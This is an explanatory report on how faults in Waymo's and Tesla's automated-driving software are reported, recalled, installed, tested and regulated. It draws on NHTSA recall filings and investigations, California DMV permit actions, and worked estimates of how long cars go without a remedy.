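California can ask for more information than NHTSA does because driverless cars need the state's permits. The DMV's first rules for testing automated cars, which took effect in 2014, required companies to report within ten days any collision that caused injury or any amount of property damage. They also required an annual count of miles driven and of disengagements, the occasions when the software or a test driver ended automated driving. The mileage was useful, but the disengagement counts were much less so because companies tested on different roads and used their own judgement about which events to include.

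The Public Utilities Commission also regularly collects data on trips by robotaxis that carry the public, including the distance driven. These data provide some of the mileage missing from the federal reports, but only for one state.

Since July 2026, a state law has also covered some mistakes that don't cause a crash. When police see a driverless car break a traffic law, they can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. There can therefore be an official record of a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus even if it hits nothing, but only if an officer sees it.

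None of these duties applies to a private Tesla using FSD, because California regards the person in the driver's seat as the driver. After a crash that injures someone or causes more than $1,000 of damage, that driver must file an ordinary accident report with the DMV. Tesla does not have to report collisions, mileage or how many times drivers took over to the state. Since 2023, California has required sellers of new cars with Level 2 systems to explain what the systems can and cannot do, and has barred them from giving the systems names that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself.

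California's rules, like NHTSA's, depend on the level of automation, even when a company runs the cars. When Tesla began carrying passengers around San Francisco in 2025, it put an employee in the driver's seat to supervise FSD. The state treated these as cars with human drivers, so Tesla did not have to file the driverless-car reports that the state required from Waymo for trips on the same streets.

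## How quickly does a software fix reach every car?

After a company finds a fault in its driving software, each car keeps the fault until somebody writes a fix and the car installs it. Waymo applied an interim remedy on the day one of its cars drove into a flood, but had to leave the faulty software in place.

### Waymo's flood recall, day by day

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. It ended up in a creek in San Antonio, Texas (Claims Journal, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars that same day. Its Safety Board reviewed the problem on 24 April and decided on a recall. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded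 Roadway* (2026), gives 1 May as the date of Waymo's report, although the posted version is dated 6 May.

The software had recognised the water, but on faster roads it might slow the car without stopping it. Fixing this would require Waymo to change how the software decides whether to stop. The interim remedy instead kept cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, so a car that met deep water anyway would still be running the old software.

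The weakness of this approach became clear within weeks, when a Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta on 20 May before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that such alerts were only one of its inputs and that the storm had been unpredicted and rapid. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. The Next Web reported that Waymo later paused service in five cities.

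On 11 May, NHTSA had told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has finished that remedy. In November, Waymo was still dealing with floods by taking cars off the streets. It paused service in San Francisco after several robotaxis caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused service across the Bay Area before a storm arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). The traffic jams don't show whether the remedy was finished, because a car with repaired software might also block a street by refusing to enter the water.

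Waymo takes longer than a day to install new software on every car. The construction-zone fix of June 2026 took 13 days to reach all its driverless cars. A fix for passing stopped school buses took 12 days, from 5 to 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo released that fix in stages, which limits the harm if the new version is faulty but leaves the old fault in some cars for longer. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the school-bus fault, the last on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended.

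### What the rules require

Part 573 of the federal transport regulations governs the maker's report to NHTSA, and Part 577 governs its letters to owners.

Under Part 573, a maker must report within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. Waymo's board decided on a Friday, so its report was due the following Friday, 1 May. The report must identify the affected products and describe the defect, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. A maker that lacks some of this information must still file on time and add the rest later. Waymo could therefore file without a final remedy, and NHTSA could demand an amended report.

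Under Part 577, the maker must write to owners within 60 days of filing. If the remedy isn't ready by then, the maker sends a first letter about the danger and a second when it is. The maker must give NHTSA a draft at least five days before mailing a letter. It then reports how many units it has fixed, quarterly for two years and annually for the next three.

Waymo sent no letters about the flood recall, because it had no outside owners or dealers to notify and had already applied the interim remedy. The reporting rules also fit a fleet awkwardly, because quarterly reports start from the quarter in which the maker notifies purchasers, and Waymo's cars have no purchasers.

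A recall also restricts sales. When Tesla recalled its software in 2023, Alex Ansley, head of NHTSA's recall management division, reminded the company that it could not sell new vehicles with a reported safety defect until it had fixed them.

### Tesla's recall of February 2023

That recall covered FSD Beta, as Tesla then called FSD. On 25 January 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to file a recall, out of concern that the software could enter a junction on a late yellow light, fail to stop fully at a stop sign, respond too little to a change in the speed limit, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but decided on 7 February to issue a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), which Tesla submitted on 15 February, covers 362,758 cars that had the software or were waiting for it. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related,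 and knew of no injuries or deaths.

Tesla had no fix ready, so it paused new installations (Hetzner, 2023, *Tesla halts rollout of self-driving tech ahead of Investor Day*). Customers could still order the software but not use it yet, according to Kelley Blue Book. The Robot Report said that people who already had FSD Beta could keep driving with it. The pause kept the number of faulty cars from growing but didn't fix those already on the road, whose drivers remained the only safeguard.

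The update began reaching cars on 6 March, 40 days after NHTSA's request. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* describes the changes. At some yellow lights, for example, the software weighed how hard the car would have to brake against how long it would need to clear the junction. When the car went straight on from a turn lane, the software treated this as a lane change and used the indicator. Tesla kept the changes in all later releases of FSD Beta.

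Each owner still had to accept the update. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla told them to check their car's software version and, if it was too old, to tap a yellow clock icon on the touchscreen and follow the prompts. Installation would take 20 to 60 minutes. Tesla scheduled the letters for 15 April, so an owner who ignored the icon might have driven with the old software for almost six weeks before the letter arrived.

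Some owners could not install the fix because no update was available for their cars. Tesla's support page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations* lists the remedy as "not yet available" for cars with Nvidia Tegra hardware. The notice was still there in May 2026, though Tesla may have neglected the page. Different hardware can also slow repairs in a centrally operated fleet. However, Waymo applied its flood restrictions to two generations of its driving system on the same day, because the restrictions limited where the cars went and needed no new driving software.

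### Musk's objection to the word "recall"

*Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reports Elon Musk's complaint that calling an over-the-air update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" He has a point about the word, which suggests that owners have to take the car back. *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, an entry on a recall-lookup website, advises Tesla owners to contact a dealer and schedule the free repair, although most of them could install the update from inside the car.

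The argument for keeping the term "recall" is that it carries legal duties. With an ordinary update, a maker need not describe the danger in public, write to owners who have ignored the prompt, or count the cars that still lack the fix. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA about FSD Beta, and if software faults fell outside the recall system, the company could have declined to change anything, or changed the software without telling anyone why. NHTSA also told Krisher that it works with makers on their remedies "to ensure adequacy".

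Congress could keep all these duties and call the procedure a "safety update" when no workshop is involved. That would spare some owners an unnecessary call to a dealer. It might also lead others to put off the installation, because people are used to postponing updates on their phones and laptops.

### How many private cars get the fix

The quarterly counts are the best public evidence of how quickly private cars receive a software remedy. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse. It filed the recall on 12 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), and the remedy was another over-the-air update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 89.7% of the cars as remedied by the end of March 2024, 94.4% by the end of June and 97.6% by the end of September. Progress then slowed sharply,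 with 98.8% remedied by the end of 2025 and 23,728 cars remaining.

Three Tesla recalls for faulty parts, which a technician has to inspect or repair, went more slowly. The counts come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) for a seat-belt anchor, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2026) for a seat frame, and *Recall Quarterly Report 23V235* (2025) for a suspension link. The table compares all four recalls 22 or 23 months after Tesla began writing to owners.

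| Fault | Remedy | Cars recalled | Share remedied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Over-the-air update | 2,031,220 | 98.8% |
| Seat-belt anchor | Technician | 15,869 | 87.4% |
| Second-row seat frame | Technician | 3,470 | 74.3% |
| Front suspension link | Technician | 422 | 69.4% |

Four recalls by one carmaker can't establish an industry average, and the three hardware recalls were small. Still, the difference is large and in the expected direction, since tapping a screen is easier than booking an appointment. The FSD Beta recall reached 96.5% of affected cars, according to the lookup website, which uses US Department of Transportation data. The remaining 12,700 or so cars may include those with the Tegra hardware.

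It is unclear why the last few per cent of cars have not been recorded as fixed. Tesla reported that none of the two million cars in the Autopilot recall had been scrapped, stolen or exported by the end of 2025. That is implausible over two years, so some of the 23,728 cars not recorded as fixed probably no longer exist. Others may sit in garages without a connection, or belong to people who never accept updates. Even so, the number is more than five times Waymo's whole fleet.

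### A hypothetical example of remaining exposure

A completion rate shows what share of cars have the fix on a given date, but the risk also depends on how long each car went without it. The average number of days per car without the fix can be measured by counting the unfixed cars each day, adding up the daily counts, and dividing by the total number of cars.

In a hypothetical example, two companies each finish a software fix on the same morning. One runs a fleet and takes a day to install the fix on every car, which comes to 1 unfixed day per car. The other sells cars to private owners, and the share of cars without the fix halves every seven days. After *t* days that share is 2^(−*t*/7), which adds up over all future days to 7/ln 2, or about 10 unfixed days per car.

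Now suppose 5% of the private cars never update, while the other 95% update at the same pace as before. The 95% contribute about 9.6 days to the average. The remaining 5% add 0.05 days for every day that passes, so the average after *T* days is roughly 9.6 + 0.05*T* days.

| Hypothetical case | Unfixed days per car after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, fixed in a day | 1 | 1 |
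| Private cars, all update eventually | 10 | 10 |
| Private cars, 5% never update | 28 | 46 |

After a little over six months, the few cars that never update have added more exposure than all the others combined. From then on, the maker would gain little by speeding up delivery to willing owners. It would do better to find out why the other owners haven't updated, or to switch the feature off in their cars.

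Real owners seem to be slower than the hypothetical ones. If the unfixed share in the Autopilot recall had halved every week from the day of filing, about 40 cars would have lacked the remedy at the end of March 2024. The actual number was 209,254. Linear interpolation between the quarterly counts gives about 37 million unfixed days from then to the end of 2025, or 18 per recalled car, not counting the first 16 weeks.

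All these figures are averages per car, but the total number of days cars spend without the fix also depends on how many cars there are. Suppose the hypothetical fleet has 4,488 cars, as many as Waymo has, the private maker has 362,758, as many as in the FSD Beta recall, and every private car eventually updates. The fleet then accumulates 4,488 days without the fix and the private cars about 3.7 million, some 800 times as many. The private total is about 81 times larger because there are more cars, and 10 times larger again because they update more slowly. If the private owners all updated within a day, their total would still be 81 times the fleet's, and the same as that of a fleet with 362,758 cars. The fleet's total is therefore small today more because it has few cars than because it is centrally controlled.

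Counting in days also makes the fleet look better than counting in miles, because a robotaxi drives much farther each day than a private car. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, which is well over 100 miles a day for each car. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages 33 miles a day, and its owner may use FSD for only some of them. The tenfold difference per car shrinks to less than threefold when measured in miles.

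The example also leaves out the time it takes to develop a fix. Cars with FSD Beta went 40 days without a remedy between NHTSA's request and the first update, four times the average delay for private owners in the example. Waymo needed four weeks to prepare its construction-zone software in 2026 and about two more to install it everywhere, so its cars didn't get a repair much sooner. But Waymo didn't begin to lift its freeway restrictions until 25 June, while Tesla's customers could use FSD Beta throughout their wait.

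## Does an installed fix cure the fault?

By 17 November 2025 Waymo had updated every car affected by its school bus recall, yet its cars kept passing stopped school buses. A recall's completion rate measures how many cars have the new software, not whether it works. To check that, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall covered the right vehicles and fixed the defect. It has opened one on Waymo's school bus recall and another on Tesla's Autopilot recall.

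### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing, and children were getting off. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed both the stop arm and the crossing arm, which swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them.

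NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after the media reported the incident. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's own monitoring also picked up an event on 22 September, which may have been the one in Atlanta. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus pulled in its stop arm. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events found a cause, which Waymo described in the recall report published by NHTSA.

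Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had caused no known trouble until 20 August, when the company released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet seems to have had that version by mid-September. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car would then move off to make way.

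On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. In the corrected software, staying still for a loading school bus takes priority over keeping out of its way.

Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars using video from its bus cameras, and it asked the company to stop driving when students are usually picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

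One of the district's videos showed a car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Government Technology reported that the district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall, 25E084, covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the fault. But the company refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did. That figure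 covers pedestrians in general, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave near a loading school bus.

Axios also reported that five of the Austin incidents happened in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. These are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars still had the old version until 17 November. The January incidents are stronger evidence. One is the pass on 12 January that followed a remote agent's wrong answer. The NTSB recorded another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by 23 January.

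### What "most incidents came after the fix" means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It described "a large number of reported incidents" but kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

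Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it had helped a great deal, because the cars drove many more miles after it than before. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and about 50 more weeks passed before NHTSA opened the query. Waymo's weekly mileage also doubled, from about two million to four million. Assuming an average of three million miles a week after the fix, the cars drove roughly 18 million miles before it and 150 million after.

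| Share of incidents after the fix | Implied change in incidents per mile |
|---|---|
| 60% | Down by about 80% |
| 89% | None |
| 95% | More than doubled |

All three shares are more than half. The estimate is rough, since the mileage includes newer cars that the query doesn't cover, and NHTSA may have stopped counting incidents well before November. But without the confidential total, or at least the exact share, outsiders can't tell whether the fix made things better or worse.

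Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no school bus citations since March, St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but some of those months were school holidays, and a citation is issued only if someone records the illegal pass and someone with authority acts on it. Citations can also fall well short of the number of incidents. In autumn 2025, Austin alone documented 19 illegal passes, while Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault.

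### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The defect declared in Tesla's December 2023 recall was the way Autopilot supervised drivers. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and 467 fitted three patterns. In 211, the front of the car hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver appeared to have unknowingly switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

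NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for about two million cars. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five-part remedy.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers may not realise that automatic steering is off | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. If the driver then overrides the steering, the cruise control switches off too, and the car slows noticeably |
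| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop supervising during a trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

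On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation because Tesla had filed the recall, and opened recall query RQ24009 to check whether the remedy worked. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, including nine frontal crashes, six on slippery roads and five in which the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries in these crashes.

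Crashes may have become less frequent after the recall, but the count of 20 can't establish that. It covers four and a half months, which makes fewer than five crashes a month, while NHTSA had counted 216 in the same three categories in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. But few cars had the remedy at first, and the 20 exclude crashes in cars still without it. The count was also preliminary, and Tesla has often reported crashes months late.

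NHTSA had more direct reasons to doubt the remedy. When its testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

The one-pull setting was meant to prevent crashes like the five in which drivers had accidentally switched off automatic steering. But Tesla left it off by default on cars already on the road, so owners had to turn it on in a menu. They could turn it off again just as easily, and NHTSA's testers changed it while driving. NHTSA asked Tesla to justify leaving the setting off by default and letting owners reverse it, and to report how many cars had it turned on for each week. NHTSA's published crash count doesn't show whether any of the five drivers had turned it on.

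NHTSA does not seem to have published a closing notice, so the query may still be open more than two and a half years later.

### Smart Summon, corrected without a recall

Tesla's Smart Summon, a feature for calling a parked car by phone, is a more favourable case for privately owned cars. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) opened an investigation on 6 January 2025 into an estimated 2,585,000 cars. The agency had learned of 16 crashes, all through complaints and media reports. Tesla had reported none of them under the federal crash-reporting order, which applies only to roads open to the public.

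Nine days later, Tesla released its first two updates, designed to detect a blocked camera, because two cars had hit parked vehicles in snowy car parks while snow covered their front cameras. It released two more later that month because the software still missed some blockages caused by snow or condensation. An update in February improved the response to moving gates, and another in November added a second neural network to detect objects. Owners received all six updates, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026).

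NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026. By then it had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries. Tesla had supplied most of these cases. NHTSA said incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions. If "millions" means at least two million, fewer than one session in 12,000 led to a known incident, though owners may not have reported every minor collision.

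Five updates in about a month is quick, and private ownership doesn't seem to have slowed Tesla much. Whether the updates cured the fault is harder to establish. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that NHTSA found them adequate. But the agency said it closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, and added that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

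The agency also gave no incident rates from before and after the updates. Most impacts happened when the software or the person holding the phone failed to detect something near the car. The app didn't show users a complete view around the car, and none of the six updates, as NHTSA summarised them, added one.

Because there was no recall, Tesla didn't have to file quarterly counts of updated cars. The lack of counts may be acceptable for a fault that causes minor collisions at parking speed, but it would be much less acceptable for one that kills people.

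### Why a fix can fail

A fix can fail because engineers diagnosed the fault wrongly or incompletely, because it doesn't cover some rare situation, or because it depends on users changing their behaviour.

Waymo's diagnosis may have been incomplete. Its engineers were looking for the cause of a sudden rise in illegal passes, and the August release explains that rise well. But a car can pass a loading bus for other reasons. In the 12 January incident, the car stopped, sent a request for help and drove on after receiving the wrong answer. Changing the software to prioritize waiting over making way would not have prevented that.

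Part of the difficulty is how a company defines the defect. Waymo's recall covered cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off too soon. NHTSA asked Waymo about any car that passed a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause. A company can therefore fix the defect it declared without removing the danger that led people to complain.

Tesla's recall had a similar gap. On slippery roads, cars typically left their lane almost as soon as they lost grip, so a larger warning would have done little to help the driver. Tesla released a separate update to reduce crashes on wet roads, and another to address high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had included neither update in the recall.

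Engineers may correctly understand a fault that arises in rare situations but fail to anticipate all the conditions in which it occurs. Tesla knew that Smart Summon had to detect blocked cameras, yet its first updates missed some blockages caused by snow and condensation. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again in the autumn of 2026, after an update meant to stop them from doing so. Buses can arrive at odd angles or stop at unusual junctions, so a fix that works on a straight road might still fail when the car comes out of a side street, as happened in Atlanta.

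The Autopilot remedy depended on owners turning on the new setting and on drivers responding to the warnings by watching the road. Drivers could fail to do so even if every warning came on time.

Fleet operation removes this dependence on customers. A Waymo rider can't switch off the school bus fix and doesn't have to supervise the car. But Waymo depends on its own staff, as the remote agent's answer showed. Tesla could have turned on the one-pull setting for every owner, so that weakness came more from Tesla's design decision than from private ownership. A privately owned car that needed no supervision would also not depend on an attentive driver.

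Fleet operation does not prevent a wrong diagnosis or a missed situation, though it can help engineers discover them sooner.

### What evidence would show a cure

A fall in incidents is not enough to show that a fix worked, because the cars may have had fewer chances to fail. Waymo's cars would illegally pass fewer school buses in July, when most schools are closed, even if the software had not changed. Incidents per mile is also a crude measure, since a robotaxi can drive all night without meeting a school bus. The best measure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses that end in an illegal pass.

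NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. The version matters because an illegal pass on 10 November can't show whether the fix works if the car had not yet received the update.

Suppose that before a fix, a car illegally passed a bus in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the company wants to show that the rate is now below one in 10,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. With *p* at one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a failure.

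A fleet of 3,000 cars, each meeting one stopped bus per school day, would reach 30,000 encounters in two school weeks. If the company records them all, it can quickly learn whether the fix worked. But the calculation treats encounters as independent and alike. If the remaining failures happen only at a few awkward junctions, 30,000 encounters on ordinary streets could miss them.

If the company relies on the driving software to identify school buses, the log may contain neither an encounter nor a violation when the software fails to recognise a bus, and the failure rate will look lower than it is. Cameras on the buses provide an independent check. They also record human drivers, so a school district could test Waymo's belief that its cars now do better than people on the same routes.

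NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage, separately for cars with and without the remedy. This would let the agency compare the two groups over the same weeks, in similar weather and traffic. The comparison would still be imperfect, because owners who install updates promptly may also be more careful drivers. A fleet operator can make the comparison fairer by choosing at random which cars get an update first.

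Even if NHTSA had mileage data, its crash count would be incomplete because Tesla's telemetry misses some crashes. In the original investigation, the agency therefore put weight on the circumstances of each crash, including how long the hazard had been visible and whether an attentive driver could have avoided it. The same method can help test a remedy. Whatever the crash rate, the new warnings are inadequate if drivers who have them still hit things that were in plain view for five seconds.

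NHTSA also asked how many hands-on-wheel warnings Tesla's cars had displayed each week. A fall in warnings could mean that drivers were paying more attention or that Tesla had made the checks less sensitive.

Finally, engineers have to repeat these tests when the software changes. Waymo's school bus fault appeared after a routine release changed the predictions that an older feature relied on. A later release could bring the fault back in the same way, even if the original fix worked.

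## Can a regulator stop the system while a fault is open?

Proving that a fix works takes time, and somebody has to decide what the cars may do in the meantime. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways about two days after three of them drove into a construction zone. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in poor visibility. It was still gathering evidence in July 2026, and owners could use the software throughout.

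Most of this difference between Waymo, which runs its own fleet, and Tesla, whose customers own their cars, comes from California's permit law rather than from ownership. The law applies to cars that drive without human supervision, whoever owns them.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. The table shows what happened over the following year.

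| Start, 2026 | Who restricted freeway driving | What prompted it | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Waymo | Six entries into closed construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo |
| 19 May | Waymo | Seven entries in one day in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo |
| 11 November | California's DMV, within the state | Three more entries, and an attempt to pass a police roadblock | The DMV |
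| By 17 November | Waymo, in its other freeway markets | The California order | Waymo |

The 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May led to recall 26E035, which covered the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges the recall and notes that Waymo had already restricted freeway driving, which the agency had not ordered. The limits on sales that come with a recall have little effect on a company that keeps its cars.

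Waymo also decided when to lift each restriction. It lifted the first after operational changes that were not enough to prevent the entries of 18 May, and the second after a software update. In the amended recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

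The recall report describes what the software was meant to do, but includes no test results, freeway mileage or count of construction zones the updated cars had handled correctly. Waymo may have had such evidence, but it didn't have to put any in the report or wait for NHTSA to approve the cars' return.

According to the report, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. News outlets placed the return about a month later. Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) also puts it in late July. The cars may have driven without paying passengers at first, which would explain both dates.

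By the autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Waymo's next recall report lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the report as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). In April and May the company had restricted freeway driving soon after it began reviewing the incidents. This time it kept its cars on the freeway, and on 9 November three of them drove into lanes marked closed with cones.

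These were almost certainly the three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were holding back traffic while debris was cleared. Rivers reported that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

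Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates both incidents four days earlier, to 5 and 6 November. The later dates fit better with the recall report and with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on 17 November placed both in the previous week. If the later dates are right, the three cars entered the closure after Waymo's update, so the update was not enough.

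The raw counts for spring and autumn are similar, with 13 entries in 38 days and then 11 in 40. The June software may still have helped, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. As with the school buses, the share of closures that the cars handled correctly matters, not the raw count.

### The DMV's order and Waymo's response

The DMV narrowed both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for testing and one for carrying the public. It called the freeway driving an imminent hazard because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The department did not claim that anyone had been hurt. The order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later.

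To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. The DMV will review the evidence but has set no timetable, and it will keep the restriction in place if it finds that problems remain.

Waymo answered that the entries on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the DMV to resume. It also suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else it offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reported that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the DMV's word, "recurring", seems more accurate for 11 entries in 40 days.

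On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerns how its cars respond to police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view.

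The order makes a large exception for testing. Paoletto reported that Waymo can still test its cars on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The same software can therefore still drive cars past the same cones, as long as a person is ready to take over.

### Tesla's open investigations

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, PE24031, in October 2024. It had identified four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas. The question of a defect was still open in March 2026, when NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and the number of cars covered grew to 3.2 million.

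The upgrade brings NHTSA closer to seeking a recall but doesn't restrict anyone's driving. In July 2026, the agency was still sending Tesla questions.

NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE25012, in October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation of FSD running red lights and entering opposing lanes. In December the agency was still collecting information from Tesla, and it would have to upgrade this case too before it could seek a recall.

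While the two investigations are open, Tesla decides whether to restrict FSD. It could switch FSD off in fog, for example, or pause it altogether, as it paused new installations in 2023.

### Why NHTSA can't order a pause

Driverless operation in California is illegal without a permit, which sets out where and when the cars may drive. In November 2025 the DMV approved wider operating conditions for Waymo, according to Waymo's filing to the state's utilities commission. A year later the department used the same power to narrow them. Waymo had no general right to drive on freeways, so the state did not have to overcome one first.

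Under federal law, makers certify their own cars, so NHTSA has no approval to withdraw. If NHTSA suspects a defect and the maker won't file a recall, the agency must investigate, publish an initial decision, and give the maker a chance to respond before it can order one. The maker can fight the order in federal court, where the government has to prove its case.

Since a federal appeals court ruling in 1975, proving a defect has generally meant showing a significant number of failures in ordinary use. Failures still count if owners misuse the product in ways the maker should expect. This helps NHTSA in cases about driver-assistance systems, because drivers predictably stop paying attention. But when a supervised car runs a red light, both the software and the driver have failed, so the agency has to show why a mistake the driver was supposed to catch is also a defect in the car.

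NHTSA can lose such cases. In 1983 the government sued General Motors to force a recall of about 1.1 million cars from the 1980 model year, arguing that the rear brakes locked too early and made the cars skid. A federal judge ruled for the company in 1987, and an appeals court upheld the decision the next year. Most makers file recalls without going to court, but both sides know that NHTSA might have to win a lawsuit to force a recall.

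The Obama administration asked Congress to let NHTSA act against an "imminent hazard" before finishing the full procedure. Congress left this power out of the transport law it passed in 2015.

| | California's driverless permit | Federal defect law |
|---|---|---|
| Which cars it covers | Those that drive without human supervision | All cars, with or without automation |
| What the authority needs before it acts | A finding that the driving is unsafe | Evidence of a defect that would stand up in court |
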